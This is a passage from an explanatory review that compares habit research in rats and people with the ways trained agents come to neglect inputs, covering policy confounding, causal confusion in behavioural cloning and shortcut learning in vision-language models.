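5. Change the decisive fact, or swap in a natural input of the same kind that calls for a different output. Compare the share of changed outputs with the share under the null edit, and compute pair accuracy.
6. Remove the channel and compute blind retention, to learn how far the other channels suffice. Check how many answers were refusals.
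7. If the output did not follow the edit in step 5, repeat that step with any redundant channel disabled or set to disagree. An output that now follows the fact shows that the policy can use the channel and relies on something else when it has the choice.
8. Report the exact edit along with the result. If none of 100 edited cases changes the output, the true rate of change could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

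## Habits in animals, people and learning algorithms

Psychologists were changing one fact and watching for a change in behaviour long before anyone did this to a neural network. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to eat, or only because the lever is in front of it and pressing has been rewarded in the past. Adams and Dickinson developed a test to tell these apart, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Behaviour is *goal-directed* if it adjusts when the value of its outcome changes, and a *habit* if a situation triggers it and it does not adjust.

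### The outcome devaluation test

The *outcome devaluation* test has four steps.

1. Train the rat to press the lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, lower the value of the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea.
3. Return the rat to the lever, deliver no food, and count the presses.
4. Compare the count with that of rats whose food has kept its value.

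Withholding the food in step 3, which psychologists call testing *in extinction*, prevents the rat from learning during the test that pressing now brings food it dislikes. If the lever still delivered the food, a rat pressing from habit would taste it, dislike it and learn to press less, just as a goal-directed rat would. Without the food, devaluation can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer good. Rats also press less because no food arrives, but so do the comparison rats, so the effect of devaluation is the difference between the two groups.

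Adams reported in 1982 that rats lose this sensitivity after long training. *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) describes a later experiment with 32 rats. The moderately trained rats had earned 120 deliveries of sugar solution and the overtrained rats 360. Half of each group then ate their fill of sugar, and the other half ate their usual chow. The chow works as a null edit because it fills the rat without making it tired of sugar. In a five-minute test, moderately trained rats pressed less if they had filled up on sugar. Which food the overtrained rats had eaten made no detectable difference to how much they pressed.

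*Contingency degradation* changes the effect of the action rather than the value of the outcome. Dezfouli and Balleine describe a severe version with the same rats. Sugar now arrived every ten seconds without pressing, and each press delayed it by ten seconds, so the best policy was not to press. Comparison rats received sugar at the same moments whatever they did. The moderately trained rats pressed less than their comparison group, but the overtrained rats did not.

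Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), overtrained rats stay sensitive if they have two different actions for two different foods. The last action before the reward, entering the compartment where the food arrives, also seems to stay sensitive after overtraining, though the evidence for this is thinner. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found rats that were sensitive in the middle of training but not early or late. Their earliest test came after two days, so those rats were insensitive before they had much time to form a habit.

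### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning offers two ways of choosing that behave much like the two kinds of rat. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action in each situation, its estimate of the reward to come, and corrects it after each attempt:

V ← V + α (r − V)

Here r is the reward received and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A *model-based* learner, or planner, stores what each action leads to and computes the value when it has to choose:

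V(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × current worth of the outcome

Suppose pressing the lever has always brought a pellet worth 1, and the pellet then becomes worthless. With α = 0.1, each worthless pellet reduces the stored value by 10%, so the value is 0.9 after one pellet, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 after ten, and below 0.1 only after 22. A planner that knows the pellet is now worthless replaces 1 with 0 in its sum and gets the correct value before it presses again.

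The stored value lags further when several actions lead to the reward. If the rat must press the lever and then enter the food compartment, a model-free learner updates the value of pressing towards the stored value of entering, and uses the pellet itself to update only the value of entering. The first worthless pellet therefore leaves the value of pressing at 1. After ten, the value of entering is 0.35 and the value of pressing is still about 0.74.

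### Which system controls the action

Studies of brain damage in rats suggest that animals have both systems. Daw and colleagues note that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. If both systems are present, the animal needs some way to choose between them when they favor different actions.

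Daw and colleagues propose that the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. In their model, each system has a probability distribution over the value of an action, and the animal uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. Suppose the planner's estimate of the value of pressing is 0 with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 1 with a variance of 0.01. The animal then uses the stored value and presses for food it no longer wants.

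The two variances change differently with training. The planner's estimates are more certain early on because it makes better use of scarce experience: one new fact about the task immediately affects the value of every action that leads to that part of the task. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the planner's search adds noise that practice does not remove. Stored values need no search, so after long training the stored value of the lever press becomes more certain than the planner's estimate, and pressing becomes a habit. Entering the food compartment takes one fewer step of search, so the planner keeps control of it. The planner also keeps control when there are two actions and two foods, because the same amount of training then gives less experience of each action and food, which increases the uncertainty of the stored values more than that of the planner's estimates.

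The simulations reproduce all these patterns, but only qualitatively. The account depends heavily on the assumed search noise, because without it the planner would have no lasting disadvantage. If the assumption is right, habits resemble efficient neglect, in which the animal stops consulting the value of the outcome when doing so no longer improves its estimates.

### A habit still responds to its trigger

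A habit in this sense still depends on the situation that triggers it, so it is not open-loop. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press two levers, with signals linked to particular levers. Devaluing the reward did not reduce their pressing, but which lever they pressed still depended on the signal.

The same goes for the warehouse robot. Suppose its owners reroute the traffic so that halting at the lamp no longer protects anyone. A robot that halts from habit will still halt whenever the lamp is lit and drive whenever it is dark. Every test of whether the robot uses the lamp will correctly show that it does, but the robot does not respond to the fact that halting has become pointless. A robot that drives past a lit lamp when halting would still protect people has the opposite fault, because it ignores the evidence that it should halt now.

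### Habits as action sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine have a different theory, in which habits do become open-loop. They start from a weakness in the model-free account. It explains why overtrained rats ignore devaluation, because the test gives them no new experience of the food, but it has trouble with the contingency test, where pressing delays the sugar and pausing brings it sooner. A model-free learner should learn from this feedback, yet the overtrained rats kept pressing. A very low learning rate would explain the continued pressing but not the insensitivity to devaluation, since the devaluation test gives no feedback to learn from. They concede that some other variant of model-free learning might account for both results.

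Their alternative is that practice joins separate actions into a sequence that runs without checks in between. Suppose an animal in state s takes action a, arrives in some state s′, and takes a′ without checking which state it has reached. What it expects to lose is

loss = E[ V(s′) − Q(s′, a′) ]

where Q(s′, a′) is the value of taking a′ there and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. Not checking saves τ seconds. If the animal earns R̄ per second on average, the saving is worth R̄τ, and the actions join into a sequence when R̄τ exceeds the loss. If a′ is the best single choice for an animal that cannot tell which state it is in, the loss is exactly the value of information about s′.

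For example, suppose a′ is the best action half the time, and the other half it yields one drop of juice where another action would yield two. Not checking therefore loses half a drop on average, whatever the animal's reward rate. In their simulations, Dezfouli and Balleine assume that planning a choice takes 0.4 seconds and continuing a sequence takes 0.1, so not checking saves 0.3 seconds. An animal earning one drop per second could earn 0.3 drops in that time, which is less than the loss, so it should check. At two drops per second it could earn 0.6, so it should stop checking.

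Several older experiments are consistent with this. When people or monkeys press buttons in response to lights that follow a fixed order, they speed up with practice, and if the set-up allows it they often press before the light comes on. Monkeys trained on a three-button sequence kept pressing the old third button for a trial or two after a different one lit up. Rats that learn to turn right for food in a T-shaped maze can be tested from the opposite side. After moderate training they turn left, following the landmarks in the room, but after overtraining they turn right.

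The theory also explains why such a sequence is slow to break up. While it runs, the animal doesn't evaluate the individual actions, so the estimated loss is never updated and only a fall in the average reward can end the sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine infer that if a change creates a better option without lowering the average reward, the animal will carry on as before. In their simulations, devaluation after 3,000 choices reduced lever pressing at once, but after 9,000 choices, pressing continued until the lack of reward had lowered the average.

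The decision to start a sequence can still be goal-directed. In a 2009 experiment, rats learned to press two levers in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When one food lost its value, the rats less often pressed the levers in the order that produced it. The table compares the three kinds of control.

| Kind of control | Depends on the trigger | Depends on observations along the way | Depends on the outcome's current value |
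|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-free habit | yes | yes | only after new experience of the action and its outcome |
| Action sequence | yes, at the start | no | when choosing whether to start |

The last two are hard to distinguish from choices alone. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers a standard laboratory task in which a person makes a choice, sees one of two screens, and chooses again. A planner that sometimes commits to both choices in advance can produce the pattern that researchers usually read as model-free learning. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check whether the second choice depends on the screen.

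### Habits from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits require only repetition, not stored values. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) that the motive was a problem with model-free learning. It is driven entirely by reward, so it is a poor model of behaviour whose defining feature is insensitivity to its outcome.

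A simple repetition rule keeps a strength H for each action and moves it towards 1 when the animal takes the action and towards 0 when it takes another:

H ← H + α (1 − H) if taken, H ← H − αH if not

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, ten presses for a worthless pellet weaken the habit under the reward rule, lowering its stored value from 1 to about 0.35. Under the repetition rule, the same ten presses strengthen the habit, raising its repetition strength from 0.5 to about 0.83.

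Nebe and colleagues tested the idea in people with two new tasks. In one, they varied how often people chose an option independently of its reward. In the other, people followed instructions and received no reward. Choices made more often in training became more habitual, which suggests that habits can form without reward. But this measure of habit was only weakly related to devaluation and the other standard measures, and unrelated to the habits people reported in daily life. Either repetition produces a distinct kind of habit, or several of the tests measure something other than habit.

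### Putting a price on information

*Policy compression* explains repetitive behaviour by the cost of using information about the situation. The measure of use is the mutual information I(S;A) between the state S and the action A. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, set an upper limit on it. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, subtract its cost from the reward, which yields the same trade-off:

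maximise E[reward] − λ I(S;A)

where λ is the price of one bit. The best policy then has the form

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) · 2^(Q(s,a)/λ)

P(a) is how often the policy takes action a across all states, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward for taking it in state s. When the penalty for using information about the state is small, the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state. As the penalty grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the policy's action probabilities approach P(a) in every state.

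This theory applies directly to neglected inputs because the penalty depends on how much actions depend on observations. Suppose the warehouse robot has the same rewards as before (1 for continuing safely, −10 for continuing into danger, 0 for stopping). If the aisle is safe on 95% of runs, it is optimal to ignore a perfect lamp completely only when the penalty exceeds about 6.4 units of reward per bit. If the aisle is safe on 99.9% of runs, the threshold is about 1.1. A moderate penalty can therefore eliminate the response to a rare warning but not to a more common one.

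Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each of three pictures. If two pictures share a correct key, a compressed policy should lean towards that key for the third picture too, while an ordinary reinforcement learner would spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong keys. People did lean towards the keys they used most, and did so more when correct keys overlapped more, when they had more to remember, and when they were under time pressure. Models with no penalty on state information could not account for the results.

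Wu and Sims added the penalty to a learning algorithm and trained it on two small navigation tasks, moving the hazards every 100 attempts. Agents with a higher penalty lost less reward just after each change, because their behaviour had depended less on details that were now out of date, but they earned less reward once they had adapted. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) similarly argues that ignoring input can make an agent robust, since corrupting a random bit will seldom change the behaviour of an agent that ignores 99.9% of its input bits. This helps when the ignored bits are noise, but it does harm if they include the signal from the lamp.

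### Whether overtraining creates habits in people

As of 2009, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people insensitive to devaluation. In that experiment, reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had 32 people press buttons for chocolates and corn chips. Half trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and half for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and took a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they were tired of, while the three-day group pressed about as much for both.

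De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in five experiments and failed each time. Based on the original effect size, 16 people in total should have been enough, but they used at least 24 per group to detect an effect about half as large. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock, with either 6 or 99 training trials, before the experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shock generator. Ninety-nine trials in one sitting may have been too little training, but this objection applies less to the two experiments that used Tricomi and colleagues' own task.

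Later work has not settled the matter in either direction:

- *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training out of the laboratory and into a game on people's phones. Longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who trained most and earned most, were more likely to stay goal-directed.
- *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) raised the value of some outcomes as well as lowering others. People performed better where an outcome had stayed valuable than where it had just become valuable, which is what a habit of not responding, or the lack of a habit of responding, would produce.
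- Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other classic test, with the result their title gives.

The phone study is good evidence that overtraining can produce habits in people. The failures to find this effect show that either short laboratory training rarely produces habits or the tests rarely detect them. Nebe and colleagues suspect both, since telling people that a reward has become worthless encourages them to stop and think.

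Even a clear failure to adjust could come from either a strong habit or weak planning, and de Wit and colleagues point out that the usual tests cannot separate the two. They think weak planning better explains why people with compulsive disorders often do badly on these tests. In an exploratory analysis from the phone study, people who relied more on model-free learning in a separate task were more goal-directed, the opposite of what the standard account predicts.

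### What carries over to trained networks

The logic of the devaluation test also applies well to artificial systems. A tester can tell a system that an outcome has lost its value, leave the situation otherwise unchanged, give no feedback, and see whether the system's action changes. If the network's weights are fixed, the test cannot retrain it, although a language model may still pick up feedback from earlier in the same transcript. The test complements channel ablation because a system can read its observations well and still pursue an outcome that no longer matters.

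The explanations apply less well to trained networks. "Model-free" describes how an algorithm trains a network, not what the trained network computes. A network trained purely on reward could still learn to respond to new information about an outcome's value if that information was useful in its training tasks. There is also no reason to assume that a network contains two systems, with the more certain one controlling its behavior.

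Learning algorithms also differ from animals and people in what they lose by using information. An animal that stops to look loses time, and a person who keeps more in mind has less capacity for other things. An ordinary network processes its whole camera image at every step, whether or not the lamp changes the action, and doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Using information lowers the reward only if engineers add a penalty for it, as Wu and Sims did. Without that penalty, the neglect must have another cause, such as training in which the signal seldom mattered, as with Galozy's agents.

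The animal research also does not show that more training always makes behaviour more rigid. Even in rats, the effect depends on the number of actions and their distance from the reward, and most attempts to produce it in people have failed. Experiments on networks are needed to determine whether further training makes a network more or less dependent on an input.

The word "habit" can mislead when an agent neglects evidence. Some reinforcement learning researchers speak of "bad habits" in agents whose own regular behaviour makes an observation redundant, and people might say the same of a language agent that persists with a task despite signs that it should stop. Devaluing the outcome would not reveal either fault, because an agent could abandon a goal as soon as it became worthless, yet ignore every observation that should have changed its actions while the goal was still worth pursuing.

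## How a settled policy makes its own observations redundant

If a game always starts in the same state and responds to the same moves in the same way, a player who has found a good sequence of moves can repeat it without looking at the screen. Atari 2600 games work this way because the console had no source of randomness. Hundreds of research papers have used these games to test reinforcement learning, so it matters how well an agent can do by memorising moves.

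### Memorised games

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, measured this with a method called the Brute. It keeps a tree of everything it has done and seen, gives each branch a value, and follows the best branch found so far, with an occasional random move to search for a better one. The tree records the screens, but in a deterministic game the moves alone determine each screen, so the recorded screens add no information. The Brute also can't apply what it learned on one screen to a similar one. It still scored about twice as much as DQN, a well-known neural-network learner, in two of five games. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

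The remedy Machado and colleagues proposed is *sticky actions*. At every step there is a fixed probability, here 25%, that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If an agent makes 20 moves in a row, each different from the last, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The Brute therefore keeps landing on branches it has never tried, and its scores collapse, while DQN's barely move:

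| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

A common alternative to sticky actions was to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. That changes only the starting point, and methods like the Brute still perform well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, made sticky actions its default.

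Ordinary neural networks can also end up ignoring the screen. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) reduced trained Atari policies to small finite-state machines, whose logic is readable. In Bowling and Freeway, the machines treated every image the same. The Freeway policy pressed Up at every step. The Bowling policy played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop, which was not obvious from watching it play. A channel ablation would expose the Freeway policy, but sticky actions would not, because repeating the previous action changes nothing when every action is Up.

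### Replaying actions in moving water

A fixed action sequence can also work in physical systems, which are noisier than Atari games. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to rotate a cylinder in a tabletop water channel to either increase or reduce the drag on it. The agent received the drag, the motor's speed, its own last command and a detailed live map of the flow. They then recorded the agent's actions and replayed them as a fixed sequence, without any observations. They also trained agents without the flow map.

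| | Change in drag when maximising | Change in drag when minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the flow map | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Replay of its recorded actions | +23.2% | −32.1% |
| Agent trained without the flow map | +1.8% | −31.4% |

The replays did almost as well as the live agent, even though the flow is chaotic. But none of the ten agents trained without the flow map learned to increase drag well, probably because rotating the cylinder usually reduces drag at first, even in runs that later increase it, so early feedback discourages the right behaviour. An observation can therefore be decisive for learning a policy even if it is almost useless for repeating the result. An engineer who measured its value only on the finished behaviour might remove a sensor needed for the next round of training.

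The replays show that the task can be done open-loop, but not that the agent's policy was open-loop. The agent may have been responding to the flow throughout, but in nearly the same way each run. The water also settled for a minute before each run, so every run started under similar conditions. Terpin and D'Andrea have not yet tested replays against a disturbance, where feedback should matter most.

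### Policy confounding in a T-shaped maze

In a deterministic game, the environment's regularity makes observation unnecessary. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes agents that create this regularity through their own behavior. Its main example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows which goal is correct. The agent can remember past observations and always sees its own location. It earns 1 for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step.

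Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can infer the signal from its location instead of remembering it to the end. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green. As long as the two paths don't overlap, the agent can forget the signal from the second step onwards and still earn the maximum reward.

Suppose the agent takes the matching path with probability q. Near the end, an agent that relies on its location picks the correct goal with probability q and earns an average of 2q − 1, ignoring the step penalty. An agent that remembers the signal can cross over if necessary and earns 1. Remembering the signal therefore adds 2(1 − q) to the average reward. This gain shrinks as the policy improves, from 1 when the agent chooses its path at random to 0.2 when q is 0.9 and 0.02 when q is 0.99.

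Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. The policy is a common cause that links the signal to the agent's later locations, much as the hour of the day linked the lamp to the warehouse robot's halting. Unlike a shortcut in a dataset, which exists before training begins, this correlation appears only because the agent behaves consistently.

### What a policy needs to know

A *state representation* Φ keeps some of the variables that describe a state s and drops the rest. It is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict both the reward and their own next values:

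R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a), for every state s and action a

It is *minimal* if dropping any further variable would break one of these equations. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location.

Suau and colleagues call the policy-relative version π-Markov. It requires the equations to hold only in the states that a policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. Under the settled policy, location alone meets this weaker requirement after the first step.

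For any policy, a representation that must predict correctly only in the states the policy visits provably never needs more variables than a minimal representation that predicts correctly in every state, since the latter already covers the visited states. It sometimes needs fewer, because a variable may matter only in states the policy never reaches. In the extreme case, a policy of staying put needs no variables because nothing ever changes.

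Under the settled policy, an agent that reaches the green goal always earns 1. But if an experimenter places the agent there, it earns 1 or loses 1, depending on a signal that its representation has dropped. A representation is confounded when its predictions under the policy differ in this way from its predictions under intervention. Suau and colleagues prove that a policy-relative representation that uses fewer variables than a minimal one is always confounded.

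A settled policy can also come to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, it can work out its position from a step counter alone. A policy that relies on the counter works until something delays the agent by one step.

### Off the usual path

To test whether trained agents forget the signal, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze. The ice pushes an agent on the upper path down to the lower one, and vice versa. Agents could reach all these positions in the original maze, so only the combination of signal and location is new. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from the current policy's runs, could no longer choose the correct goal.

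A second test measured how much the agent's actions depended on the remembered signal. The experimenters swapped the signal from green to purple, left the rest of the agent's input unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 training steps, it had a large effect near the goals, where the agent has to choose. By 30,000 steps that effect was fading, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown.

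The same thing happened in two other small worlds:

| Task | What the agent should keep track of | What stands in for it | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal | Which path it is on | Ice moves it to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key | Its position in the corridor | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | Which column it is in | A sign forces it into the other row |

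In all three, PPO's performance in the altered version first rose and then fell as the agent committed to one route. Its performance in the original version stayed high, so an engineer who watched only the training score would have missed the decline.

Suau and colleagues tried several remedies that broaden the range of experience:

- DQN learns from a store of past experience, much of it collected under earlier policies. With 100,000 experiences in the store, it stayed optimal in both versions of all three tasks. With only the latest 10,000, it too declined in the altered T-maze.
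- When DQN with the small store kept taking random actions 10% of the time, it could still cope with the ice.
- Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-maze. Added randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Suau and colleagues built these tiny worlds to expose the problem, so the worlds don't show how often it occurs in realistic tasks. Their everyday example is an office robot that takes a direct corridor for coffee and goes to the printer room for photocopies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy.

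### Why more training does not cure it

Further training in the original maze does not restore what the policy has lost, because the policy is already optimal there and nothing on its usual route reveals a mistake. On each further run, the upper path leads to the green reward. The early runs in which path and signal disagreed are no longer in the training data, and later updates can overwrite what the network learned from them. The agent itself makes these informative situations rare by becoming good at its task, whereas in Galozy's experiments the engineer made one mode rare and the agents' dependence on the signal weakened.

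Training on the icy maze alone would probably not restore the agent's memory either. If the ice always moves the agent to the other path, an agent on the lower path beyond the ice must have seen green. Its location still reveals the signal, but each path now corresponds to the opposite signal. The agent needs to remember the signal only if it cannot predict whether it will slip.

A policy may keep using an observation that it could safely ignore. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory on pairs of games that differ only in whether the screen shows everything the agent needs. When it does, earlier screens are useless, and the networks could bypass their memory. Yet their value estimates depended on screens from throughout the run. In one demonstration, adding random noise to a single past screen changed the chosen action 50 steps later. Such noise is unlike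 anything in training, so it may exaggerate the dependence, but the result shows that training had not removed every redundant input. Redundancy removes the reward for using an observation, but whether the network then stops using it depends on the algorithm, the architecture and the data.

### Copying the previous action

An agent that learns from demonstrations can pick up a similar correlation without having caused it. In *behavioural cloning*, engineers train a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. Suppose a person drives the warehouse robot and changes the command at one time step in 50. A policy that always repeats the previous command matches 98% of the demonstration, but it will never move a robot that starts out stationary.

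De Haan and colleagues called this problem *causal confusion* in 2019. The previous action predicts the next one because both follow from what the demonstrator saw, but the policy treats the previous action as the cause of the next. Researchers call such a policy a *copycat*. Wen and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving a policy more history can make it perform worse, even though it then has more information.

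Most experiments used a few hundred demonstrations at most, so it was unclear whether more data would solve this. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed that limit by using simulated robot arms and a scripted demonstrator that moves in a human-like way and can generate fresh data throughout training. Policies that saw the previous 24 states as well as the current one predicted the demonstrator's actions better than policies that saw only the current one, but could do worse when they controlled the arm. Overfitting cannot be the reason, because the data never repeated. Causal confusion could explain the result, but so could the fact that longer inputs can differ from the training data in more ways. Park and Levine don't settle which explanation is right.

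In the same experiments, ignoring some observations helped. Policies that took a new observation at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that took one observation and then carried out 25 actions in a row could do them. One reason is that the demonstrator was following a plan that the current state didn't reveal, and a run of 25 actions preserves more of that plan. When the demonstrator drew a new plan at every step, the difference in performance shrank but didn't disappear. Unlike the agents in the maze, these policies use a new observation after each run of actions.

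Park and Levine also trained policies on inputs that contained the same information at different scales, for example with the position coordinates multiplied by 10 or by 0.1. The policies had nearly the same training error but very different success rates. Prediction error on the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of which inputs a policy relies on once it is in control.

### A variable that stays in view

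In Diversion, every observation includes the agent's row, yet an agent trained with PPO still came to ignore it. This is evidence against explaining the T-maze as a memory problem, in which an agent would recover if it could look at the signal again.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a version of Key2Door in which the observation always shows whether the agent has the key. The agent starts near the key, collects it and walks right to the door. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key. Agents trained in one common way still learned to choose their actions based on location alone. When they started next to the door without the key, they walked to the door anyway.

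The cause lies in how strongly each experience changes the policy. Some algorithms weight an action by its value Q, the reward that follows it on average. Others use the *advantage*, which subtracts the average value V of all the states that the network treats as the same:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Suau works out both weights for moving right in the cell next to the door, for a network that sees only its location:

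| Chance of taking the best action | Visits on which the agent has the key | With the key: Q | With the key: advantage | Without the key: Q | Without the key: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

When Q is the weight, every success pushes the policy at full strength towards moving right, while a failed attempt without the key has zero weight and so no direct effect. If the advantage is used instead, a routine success has almost no effect and a failure pushes the policy strongly away from moving right. Suau proves that this pattern is general. The advantage equals (1 − p) times the difference between the action's value and the average value of the alternatives, where p is how often this state and action occur among all those the network represents identically.

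In all three small worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered version, while those trained on Q did poorly in the altered one. Yet PPO normally uses advantages, and it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this failure to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a common spread, which makes the small weights large again. When Suau switched the rescaling on in Key2Door, the agents failed in the altered version. Larger batches partly made up for using Q in Key2Door and Diversion but did little in the T-maze.

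The last row of the table suggests that the advantage protects mainly by changing the network very little. Once the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, it arrives without the key on at most about one visit in a thousand, so the large negative weight rarely applies. But the tiny weight on routine successes stops them from overwriting what the network learned earlier. The same row may explain why random actions did not help in Key2Door, since even a rather erratic agent nearly always has the key when it reaches the door.

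The T-maze results have another possible explanation. Agents trained on advantages kept varying their routes, while those trained on Q settled on one route for each signal. An agent that varies its route still needs the signal, so this variety may have kept the agents dependent on it, regardless of how the weights directly affected the network. Suau does not claim that the remedy will work in more complex tasks.

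An engineer repairing such an agent would want to know how much of it needs retraining. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's lost reward into two parts. *Recognition regret* is the loss that would remain even if the agent made the best possible decisions from the features its network extracts. *Decision regret* is the further loss from the decisions it actually makes. They estimate both by freezing the part of the network that extracts features and retraining the part that chooses actions. If this retraining restored the Diversion agent's performance in the altered maze, its features must still have contained the row. Otherwise, the network would have to learn to register the row again.

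Looking again is harder when it takes an action. Suppose the signal in the T-maze stays lit at the start, and the agent slips on the ice after four steps. Going back to the signal and returning takes eight steps, which reduces the reward of 1 at the correct goal by 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is still better than guessing, which earns 0 on average. The settled policy does worse than guessing because its new location leads it to the wrong goal every time. But nothing prompts it to go back, because its location still determines which goal it picks and going back never increased its reward on its usual route.

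The agents in these experiments did not have that choice. Terpin and D'Andrea propose an experiment in which the agent can request the flow map but incurs a penalty for doing so. This would show whether an agent that has stopped requesting the map starts again when the water changes.

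## Shortcut learning: one input standing in for another

In the T-maze, the signal became redundant because the agent had settled on a route. Training data can also contain a redundancy from the start, as in the warehouse, where the clock predicted the lamp.

Geirhos and colleagues described the general problem as *shortcut learning* in 2020. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) summarises it this way: a policy exploits a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and fails when conditions change. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right.

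Sometimes the shortcut is a whole channel that stands in for another. For a right answer Y and two channels X and Z, the conditional mutual information can be written as

I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z. If Z alone determines the answer, H(Y|Z) is zero, so X adds nothing and training has no reason to use it. As with the lamp and the clock, the reverse may hold too, so the formula does not show which channel the network will neglect.

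### A near-minimal loss without looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, apply this reasoning to models that answer questions about images. Training usually minimises the average of −log p(right answer), known as the cross-entropy loss. With question Q, image V and answer A, no model can get below H(A|Q,V), and no model that ignores the image can get below H(A|Q). The gap between the two is

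H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

As with the rarely lit lamp, this gap is small when one answer dominates, even if the image always determines the answer. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that neither more optimization nor more data from the same distribution can separate a model that uses the image from one that doesn't.

That conclusion holds exactly only when the gap is zero. If the gap is small but positive, the model that uses its visual input still has the lower loss, and unlimited training on unlimited data should favor it. The argument then depends on which solution a network finds first and how little it gains by switching to the other. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the text pathway has the advantage because the language part of these models is already heavily pretrained and quickly removes most of the error that would have trained the model to use its visual input.

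The argument also assumes that questions nearly determine their answers, which holds only in some subjects. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models about 4,750 questions from ten domains, with and without the accompanying images. The images raised average accuracy by 1 percentage point on medical exam questions and by 77 points on scanned documents. These gains don't measure I(A;V|Q) directly, since a model that reads images badly may gain little from them. But a model that ignored scanned documents would have a high loss.

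Their second argument doesn't need this assumption. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss is the same whatever a model would answer when given one. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples and measured how often it answered as if the image supported the question:

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Valid images it declined |
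|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
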